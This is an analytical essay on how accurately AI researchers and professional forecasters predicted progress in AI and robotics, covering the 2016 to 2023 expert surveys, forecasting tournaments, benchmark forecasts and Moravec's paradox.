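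Results from the World Humanoid Robot Games in August leave little doubt that robots can outrun people over five kilometres, since they are faster at both 1,500 metres and 21 kilometres. The winning 100-metre time was 8.64 seconds. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) gives 9.39 seconds on the opening day, and ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) gives 8.86 three days later. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* adds that robots also beat the men's world records at 400 and 1,500 metres and in the high jump, though under their own rules and conditions.

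Robots' running improved quickly. The robot that won the 2025 half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, a slow jog at about 38 minutes per five kilometres. The 2016 forecast therefore looked too optimistic just a year before a robot reached the milestone.

The survey counts an ability as feasible if a lab could build the system within a year. Honor's representative said after the race that the company had been making humanoid robots for only a year, so the ability may have been feasible by about April 2025. If so, the forecast was three years too late instead of two.

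These results don't show that robots are generally ahead of schedule. The robot that finished in 8.86 seconds stopped by hitting a padded barrier, then fell over with sparks coming from its waist. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ABC News that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

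### What the Brier score of 0.21 contains

Rethink Priorities judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met by February 2023, while the respondents' answers implied about nine by then. To test whether the respondents had been too hopeful or too cautious in general, Rethink Priorities rescored the forecasts with every predicted wait multiplied or divided by 1.5. The actual forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better, compared with 0.26 for the longer waits and 0.29 for the shorter ones. The respondents therefore had the average speed of progress about right.

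The researchers may also have known something about which tasks would come first. Rethink Priorities shuffled the dates at random among the milestones and got a score of 0.31, much worse than the real one. But it reports only one shuffle, and another might have scored better or worse. A stricter comparison is with a forecaster who knew that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, but not which ones. That forecaster could have answered 31% every time and also scored 0.21.

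Rethink Priorities published the grades and forecasts, so readers can recalculate the score and see where the errors lie. It rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, the three probabilities used in the question.

| Forecast and outcome | Milestones | Squared gap for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, met | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50%, met or unmet | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 10%, unmet | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
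| 10%, met | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| All | 32 | | 6.80 |

The total of 6.80 averages 0.21 per milestone. More than 70% of it comes from six abilities that arrived while respondents still gave them a low probability: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, explaining moves in a game, and making a video of a scene from a new angle. All six are cognitive, and four consist of writing text or code in answer to a request. Respondents gave laundry folding a 50% probability, so it added no more to the total than an uninformed 50% guess would have.

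The rounding makes the forecasts for the six look worse than they were. Respondents gave the Python milestone a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, so their probability for five and a half years was between the two. Rethink Priorities counted it as 10%, which it acknowledges penalises the experts unfairly.

### Where the two graders disagree

Rethink Priorities and Alexander agree on 31 of the 32 outcomes. The exception is the school essay, which had to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Rethink Priorities looked for a high-scoring essay written entirely by ChatGPT but found none. One teacher had given two such history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Alexander counted the milestone as met in 2023. The two answers differ only by months, and Alexander's now seems more accurate.

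Their agreement on the rest is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not work independently. Rethink Priorities thanks Alexander for comments on a draft, and it changed two of its grades after readers objected. It first counted the StarCraft II milestone as met because DeepMind's program beat professional players more than half the time. It then decided that "the best human players" meant the very best, whom the program had beaten only under heavy restrictions. The change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens.

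The other ruling, on explaining game moves, accounts for the whole change in the score from 0.19 to 0.21. It was based on ChatGPT explaining its own Scrabble moves well and describing an imaginary session of another game.

The Python milestone also caused disagreement. In the question, the system is "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's programming model Codex had been trained on a vast amount of public code, which surely included sorting programs. One reviewer thought this disqualified it. Rethink Priorities took "given" to refer to the request, not the training, and accepted Codex. On a strict reading, language models met this milestone in a way the question was meant to rule out.

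The graders disagree more about what the results mean. Rethink Priorities concluded that people should trust the experts' remaining forecasts slightly more than before. Alexander was at first more impressed. He counted six milestones that the 2016 respondents had predicted too early and six that they had predicted too late, and only Angry Birds had fallen outside the range they were 90% sure of. He changed his mind when he looked at the next survey that repeated all the questions.

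### How the forecasts moved in 2019 and 2022

Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019 and got usable forecasts from 296 of them. They reused 18 of the 2016 milestones but asked when each would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. The new wording is easier to check and should also lead to later dates, because somebody has to choose to do the work and publish it. Even so, respondents gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of the 18. Their forecasts were 12 years earlier for publishable theorems, 25 for the bestseller and 29 for the Putnam contest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early progress with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, may explain the change for the bestseller.

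The respondents were poor at predicting what was about to happen. Five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, their median forecast for when AI would beat people at Atari games was 2024.

In 2022 Grace's team asked all 32 questions again, in the same words. About 740 researchers answered, only 45 of whom had taken part in 2016. Alexander compared the simple medians from the two years:

| Milestone | Forecast made in 2016 | Forecast made in 2022 | Shift in years |
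|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | +5.5 |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | +6 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2020 | 2025 | +5 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | +1 |
| Write a bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | −14 |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2051 | 2027 | −24 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | −29 |

A shift of six years means that researchers thought the ability was as far away as they had six years before. Across all 32 milestones, the median shift was three years. Alexander suspects that many respondents just picked a number of years that sounded right for a moderately hard problem, perhaps five to ten, and would have picked the same number whenever they were asked. In 2016, this happened to give good answers.

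The 2022 survey's forecasts were very bad. Nine milestones on the list had already been reached or were about to be, but respondents placed all of them years away. They gave eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They expected AI to win at poker by 2027, although Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, for which the median forecasts ranged from four to ten years. Alexander puts the correlation between the order in which respondents expected abilities to arrive and the actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

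That figure covers few events and describes only the 2022 forecasts, so it doesn't cancel the better result from 2016, but it does make it more likely that the 2016 result was luck. The table also shows that the 2022 respondents expected all the distant mathematical and literary milestones much sooner than the 2016 forecasts had. That change was in the right direction, though not nearly large enough for theorems. They moved the running milestone further away, which was a mistake, because a robot was fast enough four years later.

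### House wiring and the Riemann hypothesis

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and around 250 answers for each task. Grace and colleagues added seven tasks to the original 32. One of these, wiring a house, was physical, and respondents expected machines to do it by about 2040. They expected machines to routinely prove publishable theorems by about 2045 and to solve a famous open problem by about 2050.

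The researchers gave these answers almost a year after ChatGPT's release, when they had already seen language models write working programs. They still expected a robot electrician ten years before a machine that could solve a problem on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was proved three years after the survey, and AI systems settled several other long-standing mathematical problems during 2026, some with very little human help.

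We can't yet say that the date for house wiring was too early, but we can say that the order was wrong. Respondents expected the wiring to come before the mathematics. The mathematics came first, and the wiring still hasn't been done. This is better evidence of a bias towards robots than the laundry forecast, which we can't judge until 2040.

A stricter reading of the mathematical questions would be fair, but it would change the size of the forecasting error more than its direction. One question requires a system to come up with its own theorems, and the question about open problems requires it to solve one "without more input from humans", whereas Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof. Even so, the 2016 forecast would be right only if systems that can already prove famous conjectures needed another 33 years to find and prove ordinary publishable theorems alone. The early progress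 in mathematics has to do with how easily a computer can check a proof.

### Which jobs would go last?

Researchers also forecast when machines would be able to do whole occupations better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 their median dates were 2027 for lorry drivers, 2031 for shop assistants and 2053 for surgeons. They expected their own profession to take much longer. Grace and colleagues report the forecasts for AI researchers by the region where respondents took their first degree, and these range from 80 years away for Europe to 124 for North America. North American respondents expected machines to be able to do surgeons' jobs more than 80 years before those of AI researchers.

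The supplementary table in the 2017 preprint by Grace and colleagues almost certainly mislabels some of these figures, so the published 2018 version is the safer source. The preprint's table gives a wait of 31 to 46 years for lorry drivers and 10 to 20 for surgeons, which contradicts the dates in the abstract. The published version has the same numbers but gives the longer wait to surgeons and the shorter one to drivers.

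In 2023 respondents could write in any existing occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into the job families of O*NET, the US government database that Frey and Osborne had used:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
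| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Construction and repair work are not in the top five. Researchers apparently thought that jobs like theirs were the safest from machines. This may be because they know the difficulties of research firsthand and see surgery or plumbing only from the outside, much as Michie said about people not noticing their own manual skill. The order of the questions may also have had an effect, since the survey had just asked about four occupations, including AI researcher.

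Nobody can score these answers yet, because machines have replaced neither surgeons nor AI researchers. Occupations also consist of many tasks, and a single task that machines can't do can keep a person in the job. But the answers do show what AI researchers found hard to imagine, and in that respect they fit the forecasts for mathematics very well.

### Were only the physical tasks late?

The 2016 list has three physical milestones. Robots are behind the forecasts for laundry and LEGO but were ahead of the forecast for running. Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and the cognitive milestones don't contrast clearly enough with them to support one either.

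In 2023 there was hardly any contrast between physical and cognitive milestones. According to Alexander's dates, 11 milestones were due by then, and laundry was the only physical one. It was unmet, but so were five of the ten cognitive ones: translation, telephone banking, StarCraft II, Angry Birds, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. Rethink Priorities grouped the fields differently, and found that AI had moved faster than forecast in text and code, and slower in robotics and games.

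AI has been later than forecast at games, even though a player outputs only information. This counts against the idea that AI is late only when it has to move something physical. Games and robot tasks may both be late because they require a long series of actions in a changing situation, but running also requires this, and robots achieved it earlier than forecast.

Labs may also have lost interest in Angry Birds, since a company had little to gain from mastering it once programs had beaten champions at Go and poker. A milestone counts as "feasible" if a lab could reach it by trying, even if none has. But several companies are trying hard to sell robots that fold laundry, so the robots' failure to match a shop worker's speed is stronger evidence that the task is hard.

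A fairer comparison uses the four milestones that respondents expected after about eight years: translating text, telephone banking, writing simple Python code and assembling LEGO. Python came three years early, and translation probably came close to its forecast date. Telephone banking is hard to grade because the system must not annoy customers more than human staff do. LEGO is the only one of the four that AI clearly still can't do. That would fit with researchers having overestimated how soon robots would handle objects well, but LEGO is only one task, and its forecast date passed only two years ago.

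The errors in the two directions differ much more in size than in number. Laundry is almost five years late and LEGO is two years late, while mathematics came more than thirty years early. Robots would have to keep failing at laundry until about 2055 for that forecast to be as far off as the one for mathematics.

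## Did professional forecasters do better?

People who forecast regularly, for points or prize money, did no better than AI researchers on language and mathematics, even though AI researchers are not trained forecasters and many of those surveyed may have guessed. In the largest test so far, regular forecasters underestimated AI by more than AI specialists did. Very few questions about robots have resolved, so there is little evidence that good forecasters expect too much of robots.

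### The MATH and MMLU forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of progress on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The third benchmark tests whether a system can recognise what happens in short videos, and the fourth tests whether it can classify images altered to fool it. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score any system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June 2022.

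| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters were 90% sure of. The best system had scored 6.9% on MATH when they made their predictions, and they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that pace was fast. The forecasts for the two vision tests, which measure skills closer to those a robot needs, were off by only a few points, one too high and the other too low.

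The MATH result also shows how much a score can depend on the deadline. Google released Minerva, the model that reached 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had released Minerva a day later, the forecasters would have overestimated progress instead.

The prizes were small, averaging about $80 per person for each benchmark, so perhaps the forecasters did not try very hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of 2026 MATH scores from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Minerva's score in 2022 was already higher than about three-quarters of the range Samotsvety considered possible for 2026.

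Some forecasters adjusted quickly. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, near the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted a year earlier. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to users with good records, did about as well. But Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for four months, until 31 October 2022. The institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The superforecasters had proven records in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. The institute offered incentives for accuracy and good explanations.

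So far 38 of the 172 questions have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group assigned to the results AI later achieved. The questions on MATH and MMLU were about the best scores in 2024. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
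|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But better language models raised all four results, so this is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. None of the four is a programming test, so we can't use them to judge whether the forecasters foresaw AI's progress in coding.

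The Olympiad result was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If a second problem had been as hard as the sixth, neither model would have won gold that summer. The forecasts would then have looked more accurate for a while, but AI's proofs in 2026 leave little doubt that the superforecasters were too pessimistic.

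The AI experts may have done better partly because they followed the news. In the first round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Many of them had apparently not heard that a model, Minerva, had just reached 50%.

Experts also tended to expect more than superforecasters did of the technology in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

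The climate and robot forecasts are only two examples, too few to support a general rule about hardware. Both technologies require companies to build expensive equipment, but the climate questions were about cost and deployment, not about whether the machines work.

The typical participant also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the whole group's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but there is no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

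Metaculus forecasts commissioned in 2019 give a more mixed picture. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved and found no overall lean towards optimism or pessimism. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto questions whether all of these measures are informative about AI. The supercomputers in one question, for example, mostly run scientific simulations. Still, the forecasters erred in both directions on questions that did not involve robots.

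### Forecasts for 2025

The underestimate was much less uniform in a later survey by the website AI Digest. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
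| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real Python software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified both involve a lot of coding, so respondents erred in both directions even within software.

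Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low had not extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Respondents argued for high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies were working hard to raise them, and because scores usually climb quickly once they begin to rise. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the final score wasn't nearer 90%. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

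These forecasts were easier than the tournament's because they looked only a year ahead. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered later had less left to predict. The respondents weren't typical forecasters either, since AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The survey therefore shows that a group of AI enthusiasts forecast benchmarks fairly well, but it doesn't show that professional forecasters had improved.

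Even this group underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some forecasts for 2026 have also been too cautious. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence published its predictions in mid-January, and by early March AI had clearly outpaced its forecast for the length of software tasks that models could complete.

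### Resolved questions about robots

Most of the resolved robot forecasts are about vehicles. Metaculus users answered zavaindar's *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018* (2015), *Prototype self-flying taxi in 2017* and *When will WeRide begin testing their autonomous and fully driverless taxis*, about tests in California. Later questions include tdevassal's *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (2021) and Barnett's *Longbets series* (2020), on driverless cars in Las Vegas.

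| Question | Forecasters | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous cars by 2018 | 198 | 35% | No |
| Prototype self-flying taxi in 2017 | 85 | 12% | No |
| WeRide's driverless tests in California | 13 | June 2025 | April 2021 |
| Tesla demonstrates full autonomy by the end of 2021 | 122 | 1% | No |
| Driverless cars commercially available in Las Vegas by May 2024 | 126 | 1% | No |

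The last two forecasts show very little. The Tesla question stayed open until two months before its deadline and the Las Vegas one until the deadline itself, so forecasters could get them right by reading the news. The question about autonomous cars is a better test because it closed in March 2016, nearly two years before its deadline. Forecasters gave a 35% chance to something that didn't happen, a squared gap of 0.12. That is a respectable result, and the forecast was more cautious than car executives' promises at the time. On WeRide, forecasters were too pessimistic by four years, but there were only 13 of them.

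The rulings on such questions can be doubtful too. Good Judgment (2018), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, ruled in March 2018 that Waymo had launched a driverless service open to the public. The public could not hail a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat until October 2020, so a forecaster who took the question literally would have lost points.

Forecasting questions about humanoid robots often concern how many will be made instead of what they will be able to do. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) gave a 95% chance that it could by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, which suggests the forecast was reasonable. But making thousands of robots doesn't show that they can do much. Chibo Tang, an investor at Gobi Partners, told Fortune (2026) that the uses of humanoids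 were "still so limited".

One resolved question, Manifold's *Will we see autonomous humanoid farmer robots by the end of 2025*, did require a robot to work with its hands. A yes required a humanoid that could plant rice for a full day without help, and the question resolved to no. The market was tiny and used play money, so it is weak evidence of what skilled forecasters believed.

Some specialists have expected too little of robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, a roboticist who devised a set of hard tasks for humanoids describes cutting his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reports that its prediction that investment would trail off was wrong, as investment roughly doubled in 2025, to $3 billion. Both cases count against the idea that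 everyone overestimates robots, though neither proves that useful home robots are close. The evidence for overestimation comes mainly from AI researchers' answers about laundry and LEGO and from the car industry's promises, not from people with good forecasting records.

### One date for exams and a model car

Many of the best-known forecasts combine physical and cognitive tasks in a single question. The stricter of Metaculus's two main questions on general AI asks for one system that can pass a long Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), answer expert questions, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions. The system must do all of these, so the forecast date is the date of whichever comes last:

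T(general AI) = max(T(written tests), T(assembly))

Suppose a forecaster expects a robot to assemble the car in 2030 and AI to pass the written tests in 2040. Their forecast for when both will have happened is 2040. If AI passes the tests in 2026 and a robot assembles the car in 2040, that combined forecast is exactly right, even though the forecaster was ten years too optimistic about the robot and fourteen years too pessimistic about the tests.

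The combined date also depends on how closely the forecaster thinks the two abilities are linked. If each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and they are independent, the chance of having both by then is 25%. If the same advances would produce both, the chance could be nearly 50%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about robots and exams but give different dates for general AI.

Comparing different definitions doesn't separate the two parts either. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that at the end of October 2022 the Metaculus median was 2028 for the easier general-AI question and 2040 for the stricter one. The 12-year gap can't all be due to assembling the car, because the stricter question also has harder written tests. The 2022 tournament's definition of "advanced AI" had no physical task, only a Turing test, expert questions, programming problems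 and an Atari game. Superforecasters still gave a median of 2060, twenty years later than the Metaculus median for a system that could also build the car.

The changes in these dates over time are just as hard to interpret. According to Alexander, the date for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped sharply around April 2022. That month, Google showed with its PaLM model that larger language models were still improving. A month later, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

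The forecast date for the stricter question moved roughly in step with the date for the easier one. Perhaps forecasters expected the written tests to be the last part AI would pass, so progress in language brought the whole date forward. Or perhaps they assumed that robots would keep up with language models, though Gato's block-stacking was fairly weak evidence for that. Once AI can pass all the written tests, the forecast date for "general AI" depends only on when forecasters expect the same system to be able to build a model car.

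## Would Moravec's paradox have predicted the outcome?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out his paradox in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. A forecaster who trusted this in the 2016 survey would have given a later date for laundry and an earlier one for theorems, improving both forecasts. But it is unclear what the paradox implies for many tasks, and Moravec still expected robots to be doing household chores by 2010.

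### Why easy things might be hard to build

Marvin Minsky and the psychologist Steven Pinker made similar claims. Minsky wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Pinker concluded in 1994 that in AI "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Pinker's claim is by far the broadest because it covers every kind of problem, whereas Moravec compared reasoning with perception and movement.

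Moravec's paradox came from disappointing experiments in the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their reasoning programs. As Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot*, the programs reasoned about as well as first-year university students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

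Moravec explained the difference by evolution:

1. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains very good at it.
2. People underrate these skills because almost everyone has them, as Michie had also argued.
3. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain does it inefficiently, which is why it feels difficult.
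4. An engineer who wants to match people therefore has to equal an excellent design for seeing and moving, but only a poor one for reasoning.

Arithmetic is the clearest example of a task the human brain is poorly designed for. William Shanks spent years calculating π by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

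### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec also estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998) sets out the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

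1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so imitating the whole brain would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second. Moravec extrapolated from the falling price of computing and expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

The weak point is the factor of 100,000, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that in the 1970s he compared switching in brains and in electronic circuits and got one trillion. In the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. Scaling by volume instead gave a figure a hundred times his first one, about 25 years later.

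Moravec used chess to support the highest figure. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain when it beat Kasparov, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. This argument is close to circular, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency.

The estimate has held up well anyway. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, uses the number of connections between neurons and their firing rate to estimate that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is about the computing power of a single H100, a chip that AI companies use in data centres. An H100 costs far more than the $1,000 Moravec had in mind, but he was roughly right about when the hardware would exist.

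### Moravec's own forecasts

Moravec was much less accurate about robots. As Kirkus Reviews noted in 1988, he opened *Mind Children* by predicting that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years". In 1991 he described four generations of "universal robots", each taking a decade. The first would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals and do light assembly work.

| Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
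|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Not yet due |
| 1991 | Universal robots that follow fixed programs | 2000–2010 | Missed |
| 1991 | Universal robots that learn from reward and punishment | 2010–2020 | Missed |
| 1991 | Reasoning programs are "quite superhuman" | About 2031 | Already true in parts of mathematics |
| 1998 | Mass-market robot vacuum cleaners | 2005 | Met |
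| 1998 | Universal robots | 2010 | Missed |

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec called household robots the "one big exception" to the success of his short-term forecasts from 1988. Several companies had built cleaning and security robots that followed walls and markers, but few customers wanted them and the companies failed. Moravec then set new dates for household robots, adding "this time for sure!"

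Moravec gave each generation a decade because computing power was growing steadily. The four generations were meant to match the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. By Moravec's figures, our ancestors took 300 million years to get from something like an insect to something like a lizard, then 150 million, 70 million and 50 million years for the later stages. If he had divided the same 40 years in proportion to evolutionary time, as his own theory of difficulty suggests, the lizard stage would have taken 21 years and the human stage three and a half. The first universal robots would then have been due in about 2021, which was still too early but a better forecast than 2010.

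Slow computers can't explain why robots fell short of Moravec's forecast. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, his 2008 update of a 1999 article, raised the speed a lizard-level robot would need from 5 billion instructions per second to 20 billion, but kept the date of 2010. Desktop computers could already run more than 10 billion. He wrote in the same article that he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. If Erdil's estimate is right, folding laundry at human speed may be such a skill. Moravec thought that existing mechanical arms were good enough and that only the artificial brain was missing, so he may also have underestimated how hard it is to build hands and control contact.

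In 1991 Moravec also thought that robotics would solve the hardest problems of AI fastest, by adding abilities in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them. He listed neural networks among the "fads" of the 1980s. But developers taught neural networks to write and reason before any robot had lizard-level competence at chores.

### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he says that a proper test would take a broad sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. AI researchers have instead judged the paradox by the tasks that interest them. The examples here are Narayanan's:

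| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring the brightness of an image; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting share prices |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like those at the top left without anyone remarking on it, and few serious researchers work on those at the bottom right. That leaves football and web search, which seem to show that people and machines have opposite strengths.

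This effect could be strong. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each cell, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are uncorrelated. If researchers discuss 95 tasks from each of the cells containing football and web search, but only five from each of the others, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.9. An earlier post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, similarly argues that people remember the surprising cases and that the true correlation is probably close to zero.

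Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation too. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but perhaps it depends on everything that animal brains learned earlier, in which case engineers can't build it separately. Moravec's examples of successful reasoning included STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that planned how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in small worlds with complete rules. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the things that are hard for machines, so they can't also say that reasoning in general is easy.

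Narayanan's historical example is computer vision, which people cited as a case of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Researchers had developed most of the underlying ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Narayanan thinks a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics, so he considers the paradox a poor reason to count on robots staying bad at physical work.

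### How much of the paradox survives?

The objection about selection is convincing against Pinker's version, but less so against Moravec's, which never covered picking hit songs or measuring brightness. The paradox also gives the right order for arithmetic and vision. Erdil points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. Narayanan says vision took so long partly because it needed graphics chips, and Moravec had been arguing since the 1970s that vision needed far more computing power.

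One comment under the earlier post suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Each kind of skill may have its own scale of difficulty, with human tasks covering only a small part of it. Even the easiest object recognition that people do may be high on its scale, while even the symbol manipulation that people find hard may be near the bottom of its own. Within each kind of skill, tasks that are harder for people would then also be harder for machines, but machines could still be far ahead of people in one skill and far behind in another.

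Two recent benchmarks fit this suggestion. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks in ordinary computer software. What agents found difficult broadly matched what people did: they struggled with 76% of the tasks rated hard for people, 57% of the medium ones and 44% of the easy ones. But they still had trouble with short, routine tasks that required quick reactions to the screen or checking information in several forms, such as text and images. *CogToM* (2026) tests how well language models understand what other people think and feel. On most types of question, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed. On some, the models averaged only 30% to 80%, although the experts agreed more than 90% of the time. Neither benchmark involves a robot, so whatever is left of the paradox is partly about perception and social understanding as well as bodies.

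Erdil offers the best available defence of the evolutionary argument, though he wrote before Narayanan's critique. He first corrects Moravec's description of the brain as containing a billion years of experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify most of what an adult knows. Evolution must mainly have improved how the brain is built and how it learns.

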